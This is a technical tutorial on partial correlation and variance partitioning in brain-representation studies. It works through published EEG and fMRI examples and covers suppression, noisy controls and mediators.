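When people read, removing information about the number of letters from BERT, a text model, cut its accuracy by 80–100% in early visual areas but by at most 20% in language regions. The text models' fit to language regions therefore did not depend mainly on the amount of text in each scan. Removing low-level features from the speech models reduced their predictions for language regions to chance. Oota and colleagues concluded that the speech models lack the kind of meaning that language regions process. However, features of speech sounds also help to identify words, so removing them may remove some meaning too.

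The penalty in step 2 can leave the subtraction incomplete, so it is worth checking whether the residuals still correlate with the property. For a single standardised property and the 3,737 training scans that Oota and colleagues had, a penalty of 1,000 would leave about a fifth of the linear relationship, while a penalty of 10 would leave almost none.

Researchers also differ over where to remove the property. Oota and colleagues removed it only from the model, because brain recordings are noisier and the regression would be harder to estimate. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) does the same. Removing the property from the model alone resembles a semipartial correlation. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) removes the rival features from both the model and the brain responses, which resembles a partial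 correlation. An R-squared calculated on the leftover brain responses is a share of the leftover variance, so it must be rescaled to give a share of the total variance.

Removing length from the activations gives a different result from regressing it out of the distance matrix. Suppose a unit's activation is twice the length of a sentence plus something unrelated to length. The squared distance between two sentences then includes four times the squared difference in length, plus a term proportional to the length difference multiplied by the difference in the unrelated part. Regressing length differences out of the matrix removes only the part of the squared distance that is linear in those differences. Subtracting twice the length from each activation removes length's contribution to every distance.

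However, the residual method needs features for each item. The search times that Proklova and colleagues used describe pairs of objects, so a researcher could control for them directly only in a matrix. The method can also remove too much when there are many features and few items. Without a penalty, a regression with as many independent features as items would leave no residual.

### Object size in the brain's electrical response

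A study of object size shows the difference that controls make. Photographs of a bus and an apple usually differ in the real size of the object, but they may also differ in how much of the picture the object fills and how far away it seems. Lu and Golomb (2025), in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, tried to separate these three properties. They used existing scalp-electrode (EEG) recordings from 10 people who had viewed 200 photographs of objects against natural backgrounds. Each photograph appeared 80 times, for a tenth of a second each time.

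At each of 40 time points, the researchers trained a classifier to tell every pair of photographs apart from the signals at 17 electrodes near the back of the head. Its accuracy served as the distance between the two photographs, which gave 19,900 distances at each time point. They compared these with three candidates:

- real-world size, from ratings that other people gave on a scale with reference objects such as a grain of sand and an aircraft carrier;
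- retinal size, the length in pixels of the diagonal of a box around the object;
- real-world depth, calculated as real-world size divided by retinal size.

The researchers first computed ordinary Spearman correlations, then partial correlations for each candidate that controlled for the other two. The table shows when each candidate's correlation was significant, in milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

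| Candidate | No controls | Controlling for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world size | 90–120 and 170–240 | 170–240 |
| Retinal size | 70–210 | 90–200 |
| Real-world depth | 60–130 and 180–230 | 60–130 and 270–300 |

Without controls, real-world size seemed to affect the signal from 90 milliseconds. Controlling for retinal size and depth removed this early effect but left a later one. Depth lost its second period of significant correlation but gained a new one. The partial correlations peaked at about 87 milliseconds for depth, 138 for retinal size and 206 for real-world size, and all three differences were significant.

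The result for depth is less secure than the one for real-world size. A reviewer of Lu and Golomb's paper pointed out that nobody had checked the depth measure against people's perception. Because depth is calculated as real-world size divided by retinal size, controlling for those two measures leaves only the differences in depth that are not a linear function of differences in the other two. Another problem is that the scale for real-world size is logarithmic, with average ratings from about 100 for a grain of sand to 423 for a subway train. If both filled the same number of pixels, the train's calculated depth would be only about four times the grain's, although the true ratio of distances would be in the tens of thousands. The depth measure may therefore depend more on retinal size than real distances would.

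The same reviewer noted that real-world size could stand in for other properties, such as the difference between buildings and tools. In response, Lu and Golomb described the representation of size as "partially disentangled". They also added a candidate based on Word2Vec, a program that derives word embeddings from text. Real-world size still explained something that Word2Vec did not, although the two overlapped considerably.

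Word2Vec's only input was the objects' names, yet its distances had a partial correlation of 0.19 with real-world size and negligible ones with retinal size and depth. This suggests that size ratings partly reflect meaning. Word2Vec correlated with the EEG distances from 90 to 300 milliseconds. Controlling for early and late layers of two image networks left the correlation significant only from 100 to 190 and from 250 to 300 milliseconds.

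### Vision-language models and brain responses to words

Controls can also test whether one model's fit comes from another model it was built from. A vision-language model learns from both images and text, and developers often build one by training an existing language model further. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with brain recordings from 16 people who thought about the meanings of 180 words. Each word appeared in six sentences and, separately, with six pictures. The researchers averaged the responses to each word within each condition and compared the resulting matrices with those of the models.

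For the sentences, they regressed the original language model's matrix out of the vision-language model's matrix and correlated the residuals with the brain's distances. This is a semipartial correlation, because they left the brain matrix unchanged, though they call it a partial correlation. For each of three models that began with a language model's weights, the table gives the correlation before the control, the original language model's correlation in brackets, and whether the control significantly lowered the model's correlation.

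| Model (original) | Language network | Significant fall? | Visual network | Significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT (BERT) | 0.10 (0.02) | No | 0.09 (0.03) | No |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 0.01 (0.01) | No | 0.06 (0.04) | Yes |
| IDEFICS2 (Mistral) | 0.05 (0.04) | Yes | 0.09 (0.07) | Yes |

Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that VisualBERT's fit came from its training with images, while part of the fit of LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 to the visual network was already present in their language models. But the result for VisualBERT adds little to the simple correlations. BERT correlated with the language network at only 0.02, so by the semipartial formula, subtracting it could not lower VisualBERT's correlation of 0.10 below √(0.10² − 0.02²) = 0.098, whatever the correlation between the two models. VisualBERT's extra training also included image captions, so the additional text might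 explain some of the improvement. LLaVA-NeXT had almost no fit to the language network even before the subtraction. Even the largest correlation in the table corresponds to only 1% of the variation in the brain's distances.

When participants saw pictures, the researchers could control for the pictures more directly by giving the models only the words. VisualBERT had correlated with the visual network at 0.48 when it received the pictures. Without them, its fit dropped sharply, as did the fit of LLaVA-NeXT and two other models, while IDEFICS2 and LXMERT changed little. Withholding the picture removes its contribution whether or not that contribution is linear, which regression on matrices cannot guarantee. LXMERT and VisualBERT still fitted significantly better than all the language-only models, so access to the pictures did not explain their whole advantage.

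### Curved relationships and missing controls

A partial correlation above zero shows that a linear relationship remains, which can happen even if the control completely determines the target. Suppose five pairs of items have perceptual distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the target values are their squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. If the semantic distances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their partial correlation with the target, controlling for perceptual distance, is 0.98. This is because both lists curve upwards, and subtracting a straight-line fit leaves the curve in place. Converting the values to ranks reveals the problem here, since all three lists have the same order and the formula again gives zero divided by zero. Ranks would not help if the target rose and then fell as perceptual distance increased. Plotting the residuals against the control can reveal such patterns.

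A partial correlation of zero doesn't rule out a relationship, because two variables can have a strong curved relationship with no linear one. A noisy control removes too little of the confound, so some of the confound's influence can be mistaken for an effect of the candidate.

The calculation also cannot account for a property that the researcher left out. In the worked example, adding contrast lowered the semantic partial correlation from 0.32 to 0.26. A single omitted property could have lowered it from 0.32 to zero, but its correlations with the target and with the semantic candidate, with appearance held fixed, would need to have a product of 0.32 (for instance, 0.57 each). A researcher can use this figure to judge whether any plausible confound is strong enough to explain the remaining correlation before attributing it to meaning.

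## Variance partitioning: dividing the credit

In the worked example, adding the semantic candidate to the perceptual one raises R-squared by 0.083, and adding the perceptual candidate to the semantic one raises it by 0.035. These increases add up to 0.118, but a regression with both candidates explains 0.285 of the variation in the target distances. Partial correlation leaves out the other 0.167, where the two candidates overlap.

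Variance partitioning, also called commonality analysis, measures this overlap separately. It divides the explained variance into unique variance, which is the drop in R-squared when one candidate is removed from the full regression, and shared variance, which cannot be attributed to any single candidate.

### Two candidates, three regressions

The researcher predicts the target distances from the semantic candidate (S) alone, from the perceptual candidate (P) alone, and from both together:

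- R²_S = 0.50² = 0.250
- R²_P = 0.45² = 0.203
- R²_SP = (r_TS² + r_TP² − 2 × r_TS × r_TP × r_SP) / (1 − r_SP²) = (0.4525 − 0.27) / 0.64 = 0.285

The three parts follow by subtraction:

- unique to the semantic candidate = R²_SP − R²_P = **0.083**
- unique to the perceptual candidate = R²_SP − R²_S = **0.035**
- shared = R²_S + R²_P − R²_SP = **0.167**

The shared part is 59% of the explained variance. The semantic candidate explains 25% of the variation when used alone, but appearance predicts two thirds of that 25% equally well.

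With two candidates, neither partitioning nor partial correlation ever changes which one ranks first. Partitioning shows how much of the fit could be credited to either candidate, which depends heavily on how similar the candidates are. In the next table, the correlations with the target stay at 0.50 and 0.45, and only the correlation between the candidates changes.

| Correlation between candidates | Total | Unique semantic | Unique perceptual | Shared |
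|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the last row the perceptual candidate has no unique part, although it still correlates with the target at 0.45.

### Three candidates, seven regressions

A third candidate requires a regression for each candidate, each pair and all three together. Contrast (C), the third candidate from the earlier example, correlates at 0.40 with the target, 0.40 with the semantic candidate and 0.30 with the perceptual one. The seven R-squared values are:

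- one candidate: S 0.250, P 0.203, C 0.160;
- two candidates: SP 0.285, SC 0.298, PC 0.280;
- all three: SPC 0.327.

| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to S | R²_SPC − R²_PC | 0.047 |
| Unique to P | R²_SPC − R²_SC | 0.029 |
| Unique to C | R²_SPC − R²_SP | 0.041 |
| Shared by S and P only | R²_SC + R²_PC − R²_C − R²_SPC | 0.091 |
| Shared by S and C only | R²_SP + R²_PC − R²_P − R²_SPC | 0.036 |
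| Shared by P and C only | R²_SP + R²_SC − R²_S − R²_SPC | 0.006 |
| Shared by all three | R²_S + R²_P + R²_C − R²_SP − R²_SC − R²_PC + R²_SPC | 0.077 |

Adding the semantic candidate raises R² by R²_SC − R²_C when the model contains only contrast, and by R²_SPC − R²_PC when it also contains the perceptual candidate. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives the part that the semantic and perceptual candidates share with each other but not with contrast.

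Adding contrast splits each of the earlier parts in two. Of the 0.083 that was unique to the semantic candidate, 0.047 is still unique and 0.036 is now shared with contrast. The 0.167 shared by meaning and appearance divides into 0.091 and 0.077 (the sum differs because of rounding). A fourth candidate could reduce the 0.047 further.

The number of parts grows quickly with the number of candidates. As Nalborczyk's tutorial *Making sense of commonality analysis* explains, k candidates give 2^k − 1 parts, so five give 31. Researchers with many candidates often group them, for example by entering several visual matrices as one block.

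### How people and brains compare scenes

Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, applied the method to three candidates that had done well in an earlier study of scene categories:

- functions, from people's labels for the actions that someone could carry out in a scene;
- objects, from people's labels for the things in it;
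- network features, from a late layer of AlexNet.

They chose their 30 scene categories by random search. A program tried 10,000 sets, each with equal numbers of indoor, urban and natural scenes, then continued until it found a set in which the candidates were less correlated with one another than in any earlier set. The correlations in that set were 0.23 to 0.26.

Twenty people saw photographs from these categories in a scanner, each for half a second, while they judged which arm of a small cross was longer. On another day they arranged 120 of the photographs on a screen by similarity, with no instruction about what "similar" should mean. The researchers partitioned the variance in the average distances from this task and from three brain regions that respond strongly to scenes: the parahippocampal place area (PPA), the occipital place area (OPA) and the medial place area (MPA). The table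 gives each candidate's unique part as a percentage of the variance that the three candidates explained together.

| Target | Functions | Network features | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 37.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| PPA | 0.3% | 71.1% | 5.3% |
| OPA | 2.6% | 68.9% | 2.3% |
| MPA | 41.5% | 38.7% | 3.2% |

The three candidates together explained 50.3% of the variation in the behavioural distances. Functions uniquely explained about 19% of all the variation, network features about 15%, and objects less than 1%. The partial correlation for objects was still significant (p = 0.006), so a significant candidate can add very little. It is uncertain whether functions explain more than network features, because their partial correlations did not differ significantly.

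In the brain regions PPA and OPA, however, only network features had a significant partial correlation, and functions contributed almost nothing of their own. To test whether people had paid too little attention to the scenes in the scanner, Groen and colleagues asked eight people, four of them new, to name each scene silently. This raised the correlation with network features in both regions, but not the correlations with functions or objects.

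They also ran a second partition of the brain distances, in which people's arrangements replaced the object candidate. In the PPA, 25.7% of the explained variance was common to behaviour and network features only, and another 10.1% was common to all three candidates. Less than 1% was common to behaviour and functions only. So where activity in the PPA matched people's judgments, it mostly matched the part that network features also predicted.

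This does not establish that the PPA represents complex visual features. When the researchers tested other layers of similar networks, the third of eight layers fitted the PPA about as well as the late ones. In the OPA, the late layers had no advantage. "Network features" may therefore stand for visual properties of moderate complexity.

The behavioural results also show how much the unique shares depend on the stimuli. In the earlier study, which covered 311 categories, the unique share of network features was only 7.1%. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed those judgments using only the 30 selected categories, the share was 28.0%, close to the 29.0% from their own participants. Both calculations used the same people's judgments, so the choice of categories alone roughly quadrupled the share. The share common to all three candidates was 27.4% in the earlier study and 8.4% in the new one.

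### Large shares of a tiny total

The three candidates explained much less of the variation in the MPA than in the other two regions, and none of them correlated significantly with its distances. Functions had a larger unique share in the MPA than in behaviour, but this is therefore weak evidence that the region represents functions.

The distances in the MPA were also unreliable. Groen and colleagues could locate the region in only 14 of the 20 participants. Half of the participants saw one set of photographs and half saw a different set from the same categories, so the two groups' average matrices should have agreed. They correlated at 0.06 for the MPA, compared with 0.26 for the PPA, 0.23 for the OPA and 0.73 for behaviour. The researchers called the MPA result inconclusive.

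Shares of the explained variance add up to 100% even when the candidates together explain very little. Thirty categories give 435 distances. If these were independent random numbers, three irrelevant candidates would still explain 3/434, or about 0.7%, of their variation on average. Partitioning that 0.7% could easily give one candidate a 40% share, which is less than 0.3% of the total variation in the distances.

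### Three explanations of the same responses

An earlier study of the same three regions found much more overlap. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, used recordings from four people who had viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They predicted each voxel's response directly from the features of each photograph, without computing distances between responses. The same subtractions apply to the resulting R-squared values.

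Their candidates were Fourier power (the strength of coarse and fine detail at four orientations), the apparent distance to the main content of the scene, and the presence of 19 kinds of object or scene element, such as vehicles, sky and parts of buildings. They fitted the regressions to 1,260 photographs and tested them on the other 126. They did not penalize the weights, because penalties would have made the partition harder to interpret.

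All three candidates predicted responses well in the scene regions, and most of the variance that any one explained was shared by all three. Only object categories explained any variance that the other two did not. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any of the three explanations. The method could clearly favor one candidate, because only Fourier power explained unique variance in the first visual area, and only object categories did in a face-selective area.

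The variance that only object categories explain is some evidence in their favour. However, the object-category model had 19 features, compared with nine for Fourier power and five for distance, so it could describe the photographs in more detail. Some of its advantage might disappear if it were compared with a richer description of layout or texture.

The features behind the three candidates did not seem similar enough to cause so much overlap. The average absolute correlation between features from different candidates was only 0.11, though some pairs were more strongly correlated, such as "sky" and one of the far distances, at 0.39. To investigate, the researchers simulated responses from the real features, first with partly random weights and then with the weights they had estimated from the brain. Each candidate explained some variance uniquely when the weights were partly random, but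 most of the explained variance was shared when the researchers used the estimated weights.

The difference arose because the features that drive the scene regions, such as sky, distant views and fine horizontal detail, tend to occur together in photographs. Variance partitioning may therefore fail to separate two sets of features even when their average correlation is low.

Lescroart and colleagues recommended new sets of photographs that reduce the correlations between candidates but keep a natural range of variation. Groen and colleagues' search produced such a set for their own candidates. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the choice of stimuli alone, but Groen and colleagues' reanalysis of the older judgments shows that this choice can have a large effect.

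### When the shared part is negative

Two candidates can also explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, which is called suppression. The formula for the shared part then gives a negative number. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn*, give a small example with lists of two numbers:

- target = (1, 0)
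- candidate 1 = (0.71, 0.71)
- candidate 2 = (0, 1)

Alone, candidate 1 explains half of the target's variance and candidate 2 explains none. Together they explain all of it, because subtracting candidate 2 from 1.41 times candidate 1 gives the target.

This could happen in practice if a region's distances followed meaning alone, while people's similarity ratings mixed meaning and colour equally. The ratings would explain half of the variation in the target, and colour would explain nothing. But subtracting colour from the ratings would leave pure meaning, which fits the target perfectly. The partition would be:

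- unique to the ratings: 1 − 0 = 1
- unique to colour: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- shared: 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5

Colour has a unique part of 0.5 even though the region's distances are unrelated to colour. A candidate can improve a prediction by cancelling something irrelevant in another candidate, so a candidate's large unique part does not by itself show that the target reflects it.

In other cases, suppression reveals a real effect, as with the snake, rope, tortoise and helmet, where the effect of shape appears only after controlling for category. Category alone explains 0.80 of the variance in the invented target and shape alone explains 0.01, but together they explain 0.94. The unique parts are 0.93 for category and 0.15 for shape, and the shared part is −0.14.

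Less extreme correlations can have the same effect. Suppose the semantic candidate still correlates at 0.50 with the target and 0.60 with its rival, but the rival correlates at only 0.10 with the target. Separately they explain 0.25 and 0.01, and together they explain 0.3125. The rival's unique part is 0.0625, more than six times what it explains alone. Its weight in the regression is −0.31, so pairs that it places further apart have smaller predicted distances. The unique part is always positive in an ordinary regression, so it can't be used to detect this reversal.

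Rearranging the formulas shows when the shared part changes sign:

shared = r_SP × [2 × r_TS × r_TP − r_SP × (r_TS² + r_TP²)] / (1 − r_SP²)

If all three correlations are positive, the shared part is negative when r_SP is greater than 2 × r_TS × r_TP / (r_TS² + r_TP²). For correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with the target, this limit is 0.994, far above r_SP in the main example. For 0.50 and 0.10, it is 0.38. Suppression is therefore most likely when a strong candidate and a weak one overlap considerably.

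### The case against Venn diagrams

Researchers often draw a partition as overlapping circles, with the overlap representing the shared variance. Xiang and colleagues argue that this picture is misleading. It comes from experiments with uncorrelated factors, where the variances explained by the individual factors add up to the total. They identify several problems with using it for correlated candidates.

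The first is suppression, because an overlap cannot have a negative area. Xiang and colleagues calculate that suppression occurs in half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. That figure includes combinations with negative correlations, which researchers rarely choose to test, so it is not an estimate of how often suppression occurs in published studies.

Circles that do not overlap are also misleading, because they suggest that the candidates are unrelated. Suppose two candidates correlate with the target at 0.50 and 0.25, and with each other at 0.80. Separately, they explain 0.25 and 0.0625 of the target's variance. Together they explain 0.3125, which is exactly the sum, so the shared part is zero even though the candidates are very similar.

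A candidate's unique part can also be negative when the regression is tested on new data. Adding the candidate can make the regression fit noise in the original data, which lowers its accuracy on the new data.

They propose a geometric picture instead. Each list of distances becomes an arrow of length 1, and the arrows for two candidates define a plane. The target's arrow usually points out of this plane and casts a shadow on it. The squared length of that shadow is the R-squared for both candidates together. The target also casts a shadow on each candidate's arrow, and the squared length of that shadow is the R-squared for that candidate alone. The separate values need not add up to the joint one. In the two-number example, the target lies within the plane, so its shadow on the plane has length 1.

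The subtractions remain correct. A candidate's unique part still measures how much the fit would drop without it, and the parts still add up to the total if they keep their signs. The objection is to treating variance as a fixed quantity in the data that can be divided among the candidates, because how much a candidate explains depends on which others are in the regression.

### Negative and inflated parts in recent studies

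In *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 women who viewed 96 pictures of food and later rated each food for calories and healthiness. The candidates based on these two ratings correlated at 0.87, which made them very hard to separate. The researchers entered both into a variance partition with a block of four visual matrices.

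In a lateral region of the visual cortex, the visual block, calories and healthiness together explained 2.23% of the variation in the distances. The visual block uniquely explained 1.86%, calories 0.15% and healthiness 0.22%, and the part common to all three was 0.04%. These four figures add up to 2.27%, more than the total, so the remaining shared parts must sum to slightly less than zero. The published diagrams show every part with its sign and use hatching for negative ones.

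The 0.04% was significant, while the larger unique parts for calories and healthiness were not, because even a meaningless candidate slightly improves an ordinary regression on the same data. When the researchers shuffled the pictures at random, calories had a unique part of at least 0.15% in about half of the shuffles. A shared part can be positive or negative by chance, so they used a two-sided test for it.

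Marrazzo and colleagues concluded that the region reflects a general food property that combines calories and healthiness. A shared part of 0.04% is weak support for this. Their partial correlations are more informative. The correlation for calories fell from 0.028 to 0.019 after controlling for a late layer of the vision network CORnet-S, but to −0.007 after controlling for healthiness.

They also found an apparent effect of calories in the first visual area. The simple correlation there was −0.007, but it became 0.032 and highly significant after controlling for healthiness. The researchers attributed this to suppression, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. On average, healthiness correlated at −0.026 with the distances in that area and at 0.87 with calories. Putting the three averages into the partial correlation formula gives (−0.007 + 0.026 × 0.87) / √[(1 − 0.026²)(1 − 0.87²)]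 = 0.03. Two negligible negative correlations can therefore produce the effect when the candidates overlap this much.

Suppression matters in a different way when a study claims that rival candidates add almost nothing. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, trained networks to predict what a person would see after the next eye movement. They compared the best of these networks with many others, using responses in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, from eight people viewing 515 scenes.

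They measured each rival's unique contribution by subtracting the variance their own network explained by itself from the variance the two networks explained together. The largest unique contribution was 0.019, for the image classifier EfficientNet, and their network accounted for 90% of what EfficientNet explained. Two control networks with the same architecture and training images, but different training goals, had no detectable unique contribution.

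Thorat and colleagues warn that suppression can inflate the joint total, which would make the rivals' unique parts look too large. This error would work against their own conclusion that these parts are small, but it would favour a study that claimed a large unique part for its preferred candidate.

Their use of non-negative regression also limits the problem, because suppression between two positively correlated candidates always requires one of them to have a negative weight. In the example with correlations of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60, non-negative regression would change the weaker candidate's weight from negative to zero, leaving it no unique part. Suppression could then occur only if the candidates correlated negatively, as they do in very small crossed designs.

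A model can explain nearly everything that its rivals explain and still leave much of the brain region's activity unexplained. Thorat and colleagues note that even the best current models account for less than half of the variance that participants have in common.

### What to report

A reader can check a partition only if the study gives more than the shares.

- **The total fit**, as a proportion of all the variation in the target, with the noise ceiling in the same units. A ceiling given as a correlation must be squared first. If the ceiling in the main example were a correlation of 0.70, the candidates would explain 0.285 out of a possible 0.49, or 58%.
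- **The unique parts**, also as proportions of all the variation, with the sign of each candidate's weight. Groen and colleagues' 37.6% for functions and Marrazzo and colleagues' 0.22% for healthiness are not comparable as they stand, because the first is a share of the explained variance and the second a share of all of it.
- **The shared parts, with their signs.** Replacing a negative part with zero means that the parts no longer add up to the total. In the example of ratings and colour, it would leave unique parts that add up to 150% of the variation in the target.
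- **The correlations between the candidates, and between each candidate and the target.** For an ordinary regression with three candidates, these six numbers are enough to recalculate all seven parts, and to see how the division would change if one candidate were left out.

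## When the control is imperfect or removes too much

Partial correlation and variance partitioning both compare a candidate with particular measurements of its rivals, such as one group's ratings of appearance or one layer of a vision network. If the measurement captures appearance poorly, subtracting it leaves some of the influence of appearance behind, an error called undercontrol. Overcontrol occurs when the measurement also contains part of the effect under study, so subtracting it removes some of that effect.

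### A noisy control leaves a false effect

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate undercontrol with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which sales and deaths correlated at 0.49 only because of the heat. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. They then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature and the rest was noise. Controlling for the ratings left a highly significant partial correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, this false effect was significant 92% of the time.

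The same thing can happen with similarity structures. Suppose that only a perceptual property drives the target distances, and that this property correlates at 0.50 with the target and at 0.60 with the semantic candidate. The semantic candidate then correlates with the target at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Controlling for the property itself would give a partial correlation of zero.

In practice the researcher has only a measure of the property, here with a reliability of 0.70. Noise multiplies the measure's correlations by √0.70 = 0.837, so it correlates at 0.418 with the target and 0.502 with the semantic candidate. The partial correlation for meaning becomes:

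(0.30 − 0.418 × 0.502) / √[(1 − 0.418²)(1 − 0.502²)] = 0.09 / 0.786 = **0.11**

The control has removed only 70% of the 0.30 in the numerator. Noise in the target or the semantic candidate instead shrinks both terms of the numerator in the same proportion, so a partial correlation of zero stays at zero. It is therefore risky to measure the favoured candidate carefully and its rival with a few quick ratings.

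Noise can also make one property look like two, so two candidates that each explain significant unique variance may be noisy measures of the same thing. Suppose two groups of people rate the same property, each with a reliability of 0.80, and the property itself correlates with the target at 0.50. Each set of ratings then has a partial correlation of 0.17 with the target, controlling for the other set, and uniquely explains 2.2% of the target's variance. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 300 observations, both sets would be significant more than 65% of the time.

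### Why more data makes the problem worse

Fifty items give 1,225 pairs. A test that wrongly treats these pairs as independent would give the false correlation of 0.11 a t-value of about 4, above the usual threshold of 2. The table shows the results for other numbers of items.

| Items | Pairs | False partial correlation | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.11 | 4.0 |
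| 100 | 4,950 | 0.11 | 8.1 |

Pairs that share an item are not independent, so these t-values are too large, but a better test would show the same trend. Adding items makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards zero. Better recordings can even increase the error. If noise in the target had reduced its correlation with the perceptual property to 0.25, the false partial correlation would be only 0.05.

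Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard regression finds a false effect in typical studies. They assumed that the predictor and the control were equally reliable. The second column gives the control's assumed correlation with both the predictor and the outcome, which they made weaker for larger samples. A test that worked correctly would find false effects 5% of the time throughout.

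| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

When both measures are equally noisy, false positives are most common at moderate reliability, because very noisy measures make any effect hard to detect. If only the control is noisy, the false effect keeps growing as the control gets noisier.

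A noisy control is still usually better than none. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) notes that noise in a measured confound pulls the estimate towards the uncontrolled one. In the example, 0.11 lies between the true value of zero and the uncontrolled 0.30. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) proves that adjusting for an imperfect measure reduces bias in a wide range of settings, including when the measure is coarse, such as sorting shapes into round and elongated. The proof assumes the measurement error is unrelated to the candidate and the outcome once the true confound is fixed.

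A noisy control can also hide a real effect, because it pulls the result towards the uncontrolled estimate. For the snake, rope, tortoise and helmet, controlling for category raised the correlation between shape and the target from −0.11 to 0.85. A noisy measure of category would give a value between the two.

### Estimating and correcting for noise

Researchers can estimate the reliability of ratings from how well the raters agree. Marrazzo and colleagues split their participants into two halves at random 10,000 times, built a matrix from each half's average food ratings, and correlated the two matrices. From this correlation, r, they estimated the reliability of the whole group's matrix with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), because averaging over twice as many raters reduces the noise. Reliability was 0.97 for both calories and healthiness. For tastiness, the halves correlated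 at only 0.53, which gives a reliability of 0.69, almost the same as in the worked example.

If ρ is the reliability of the control and the correlations are the observed ones, the corrected partial correlation is:

(ρ × r_TS − r_TP × r_SP) / √[(ρ − r_TP²)(ρ − r_SP²)]

With ρ = 0.70, the false correlation of 0.11 returns to zero. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values and plotting the results. The next table gives the results for the main example from earlier sections, where meaning correlates with the target at 0.50, appearance correlates with it at 0.45, and the two candidates correlate with each other at 0.60.

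| Assumed reliability of the perceptual measure | Corrected partial correlation for meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.54 | 0 |

An effect of meaning is plausible here if the perceptual measure's reliability is 0.8, but not if it is close to 0.54. Westfall and Yarkoni found a similar threshold in data from 604 people. Scores for honesty and humility significantly predicted illegal drug use, beyond five standard personality traits, only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.78, and the estimated reliabilities averaged 0.74.

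With several measurements of each property, a structural equation model can estimate the measurement noise and the effects together. It treats each measurement as a noisy reading of an underlying property and estimates the relationships between those properties. The model must allow the properties to correlate, or a false effect can remain.

Correcting for noise in the control requires more data. In simulations with a control strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 200 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 when the control was perfect. They needed about 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4. These figures are for independent observations, so 2,300 pairs of items would not be enough.

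Reliability also covers only random error. Raters can agree with one another and all be wrong. If the same people rate both meaning and appearance, their errors may be correlated across the two tasks, which the formula does not allow for. A network layer gives the same numbers every time it processes an image, so it is perfectly reliable in this sense, but it may be a poor measure of what people see.

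### A control with the wrong shape

Even a perfectly measured control can leave a false effect if its relationship with the target is curved, as in the earlier example of squared distances. Converting the values to ranks revealed the problem there, but ranks do not always help. Suppose a region responds the same way to two objects that look nearly identical, while its responses to the two objects in any other pair differ by a fixed amount. There are eight pairs of objects, two at each perceptual distance from 1 to 4. The target distance is 0 for the two pairs at perceptual distance 1, and 1 for the other six. One of the pairs at perceptual distance 1 has both objects in the same category, and no other pair does.

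Category has no effect here. The two most similar pairs both have a target distance of 0, although only one of them is from a single category. But the partial correlation between category and the target, controlling for perceptual distance, is 0.48. Using ranks gives the same result, because in this example the ranks in each list are a linear function of the original values.

Comparing only pairs with the same perceptual distance shows that category has no effect. A regression can do this with a separate term for each level of perceptual distance, or approximate it with a smooth curve, though each extra term uses up a degree of freedom. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* instead subtracted a single straight-line fit from the brain distances before testing four models of meaning. If the true relationship levelled off as in the example,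 part of the visual effect would have remained.

### Confounds and steps on the causal path

So far the perceptual property has been a confound, but it can also be a mediator, a step on the causal path from category to activity. Suppose a region responds to animals because it detects eyes, fur and limbs. Being an animal determines which of these features an object has, and the features determine the activity.

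Suppose category correlates with the features at 0.60 and the features with the activity at 0.50, so that category correlates with the activity at 0.30. These are the same correlations as in the first example, so controlling for the features again gives zero. Zero was the right answer there, because meaning had no effect on the activity, but here category does have an effect and the control has removed all of it. No analysis of the three correlations can distinguish the two situations.

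A researcher should control for visible features when asking whether a region distinguishes animals from objects by anything beyond those features, but not when asking whether category affects the geometry at all, even through visible features.

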